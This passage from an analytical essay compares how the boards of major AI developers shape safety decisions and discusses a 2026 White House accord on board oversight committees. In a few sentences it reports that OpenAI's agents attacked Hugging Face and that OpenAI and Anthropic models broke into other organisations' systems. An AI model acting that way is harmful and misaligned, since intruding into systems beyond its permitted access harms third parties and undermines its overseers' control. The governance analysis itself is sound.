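DeepMind has since lost more of its autonomy. In August 2026, Hassabis stepped aside in favour of his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became chair with fewer management duties. One of Reuters' sources said Kavukcuoglu had Brin's backing. Google also moved several non-technical teams out of the laboratory. Some staff feared DeepMind would become less of a barrier to commercial interests.

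Hassabis now chairs a division of Google, not the board of an independent company, and a Google spokesperson said that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions. His position is therefore only superficially like that of founders who stay on as chair after a succession, whom Quigley and Hambrick associate with slower change.

Reuters attributes the change of leader to Google's effort to catch up with competitors and gives no safety reason for it. The change therefore doesn't count as a decision for or against safety, though it may affect later safety decisions.

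### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chair and CEO, and has more than 61% of its votes, according to the shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. In 2026, Meta classed 11 of its 12 board nominees as independent, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). Those directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then use his majority of the votes to replace them.

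In September 2026, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had nevertheless postponed Muse by several months to work on safety and security. He added that Meta had not first asked everyone else to do the same. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse an AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo necesario"* (2026) describes it as a personal AI agent.

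His explanation was partly commercial. He argued that people will not use agents that fail to do what they ask, and that companies face serious legal and financial consequences if their models cause harm. If he is right, an ordinary profit-seeking board would sometimes order delays too, at least to prevent harm that would lose the company customers or force it to pay damages.

The Muse delay is limited evidence because it relies on Zuckerberg's own account. He described the delay while arguing that each company could set its own safe pace, just after Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had called for the industry to slow down. It can also be hard to distinguish a delay for safety from a delay because the product wasn't ready, particularly when an agent's main fault might be doing the wrong thing.

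Zuckerberg and Brin, both founders with great power, also differ widely on recursive self-improvement. Zuckerberg said that developers should devote the great majority of their computing power to serving people rather than racing towards it, while Brin reportedly wanted to direct more resources to it. The category "founder control" is therefore too broad to predict much about safety.

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, which formally committed it to a public benefit. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its own mission. SpaceX, the rocket company Musk founded and runs, took over xAI in February 2026.

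No outside trust or foundation had to agree to the change at xAI. At OpenAI, two attorneys general spent months negotiating over what the nonprofit would keep. Benefit status alone gives little protection if the people who control the votes can drop it. This is one practical argument for giving someone else a right to object.

xAI has restricted a product too. In January 2026, it limited the ability of Grok, its AI model, to edit images of real people, after users had made sexualised pictures of women and children. It announced the main restriction days after Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation. Musk also supported Amodei's call to slow down, so a wish for restraint, or at least a willingness to express it, is not confined to companies with mission-appointed directors.

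### The developers side by side

| Developer | Owners and voting power | Who appoints directors | Who can dismiss the CEO | Safety-relevant decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation has about 26%; Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest | The Foundation | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | Paused training twice; withheld GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | Co-founders own about a tenth and have 50.1% of general votes; investors, employees and the public own the rest | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for four of seven seats, one possibly only with the nominating committee's consent; mainly the founders for the others | The board | Dropped its pledge to pause; later paused riskier training |
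| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Page and Brin have 52.7% of the votes | Shareholders, so in effect the two founders if they agree | The board, which the founders can replace if they agree | Dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance |
| Meta | Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes | Shareholders, so in effect Zuckerberg | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Delayed Muse, by Zuckerberg's account |
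| xAI | SpaceX | SpaceX, which Musk runs | SpaceX | Restricted image editing in Grok |

In the table, companies with mission-appointed directors are not consistently more cautious than those without. OpenAI, whose mission-appointed directors have explicit power over safety, appears to have given up the most through restraint. But Anthropic, which also has such directors, dropped an important pledge, and two companies without them held something back.

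### Outside ratings

Several organisations grade these companies. One is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. For the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, outside experts graded seven developers on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, and governance and accountability. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. Anthropic also did best on governance.

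The order matches the theory that mission-appointed directors make a company safer, but is poor evidence for that theory. The governance grade takes account of a company's legal structure and mandate, so a company can score well partly because it has a trust, even if the trust has never changed a decision. The experts also relied largely on public documents and on a questionnaire that some companies did not answer, which favours companies that publish a lot. Public information can also be out of date. xAI, for example, had given up its benefit status more than a year before CNBC revealed the change in August 2025.

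Board ratings for investors don't measure how directors handle AI risk. In 2026, the governance data firm Boardroom Alpha rated Meta's board B− and Alphabet's B+. Alphabet's shareholders had earned about 127% over the previous year, while Meta's had lost about 6%. A rating that gave weight to returns would put Alphabet ahead even if the two boards had handled AI risk identically.

### Why the comparison is weak

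Only two of the five developers in the table, OpenAI and Anthropic, have mission-appointed directors. Suppose each of them had withheld a model for safety reasons and the other three had not. There are ten possible pairs among five companies, so a pair picked at random would be these two one time in ten. Even a perfect match between boards and decisions would therefore miss the usual 5% threshold, and the real pattern is far from perfect.

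The companies' decisions also aren't independent of one another. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the news gave every developer a reason to check its own systems. The companies also face some of the same regulators, hire from the same small group of researchers and watch their competitors. When several of them become more cautious at about the same time, it is hard to tell which companies' directors, if any, were responsible.

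Accidents also distort the comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after their models broke into other organisations' systems. A company whose models had not done this, or that had not noticed, would have had less reason to pause. The number of times a company paused therefore partly reflects how many dangerous incidents it had and how well it looked for them.

Founders also chose most of these structures. Anthropic's co-founders set up a trust because they already worried about AI risk, and they might have run a cautious company without one. Musk, who controlled xAI, let it drop its benefit-corporation status. Because the same people shaped both the board and the company's attitude to safety, it is hard to separate the board's effect from theirs. The Danish foundation studies have the same problem, but they can compare hundreds of companies.

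### What would count as evidence

The most convincing record would show management proposing one thing, the directors deciding another, and the company carrying out the directors' decision. Suppose OpenAI's executives ask the Safety and Security Committee on May 1 to approve a release on June 1. The committee reads the test results, objects to the safeguards and demands another month of work, and the model comes out on July 1 with better safeguards. Dated minutes of that exchange would show all four conditions for changing a decision: a disagreement, timely information, enough votes and a result that held.

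A delay that the CEO proposed and the board approved would not count as evidence of the board's influence, however costly it was. Neither would a committee's request for a change that staff were already making. A useful record has to include what management wanted before it knew the directors' view, which an announcement that "we" decided to wait leaves out.

Minutes won't show plans that executives dropped because they expected a refusal. Drafts and messages could, for instance if an executive wrote that there was no point asking the committee for an October release. Former employees' testimony could also help, though people who left after a dispute often remember it in their own favour.

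Companies are unlikely to publish such documents voluntarily, but lawsuits can make them public. Ilya Sutskever's account of the 2023 dismissal emerged from a deposition in Musk's case, and California's suit against OpenAI may produce internal records about the incidents of 2026. A company could also publish, without giving away secrets, how many releases its safety committee reviewed each year and how many it approved unchanged, delayed or refused. If the committee delayed or refused none, it could be powerless or the executives could be careful, but a few refusals would be good evidence that the committee had power and used it.

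### The White House accord

Later comparisons will be harder because the developers have promised to adopt similar committees. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

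Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, and hire an outside auditor or evaluator. It also agreed to name an independent board committee to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal team and outside evaluators, and ensure that the company fixes any problems they find, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

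The reports could matter more than the committee because they would give directors at every signatory evidence from outside the company, which might make them less dependent on the CEO. But the companies can choose different auditors and testing methods, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two committees might receive reports of very different quality.

The clause on committees does not define independence or mention power to stop a release. A committee could let a company release a model and still ensure that it fixes a problem afterwards. Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee, whose members are all independent under stock exchange rules, could probably take on the job. Meta could also find enough independent directors, but Zuckerberg's votes would still decide whether they kept their seats. OpenAI and Anthropic already had suitable committees.

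A study that compared companies with and without a safety committee would therefore have almost no companies left in the second group. If all six became more cautious in 2027, the accord, the summer's incidents or fear of new laws could each explain it. The companies would still differ in who chooses the committee's members: a foundation, a trust or a founder with most of the votes. Comparing them on that difference would come closer to testing whether mission-appointed directors matter, provided that the committees see similar evidence and enough of their decisions become public.
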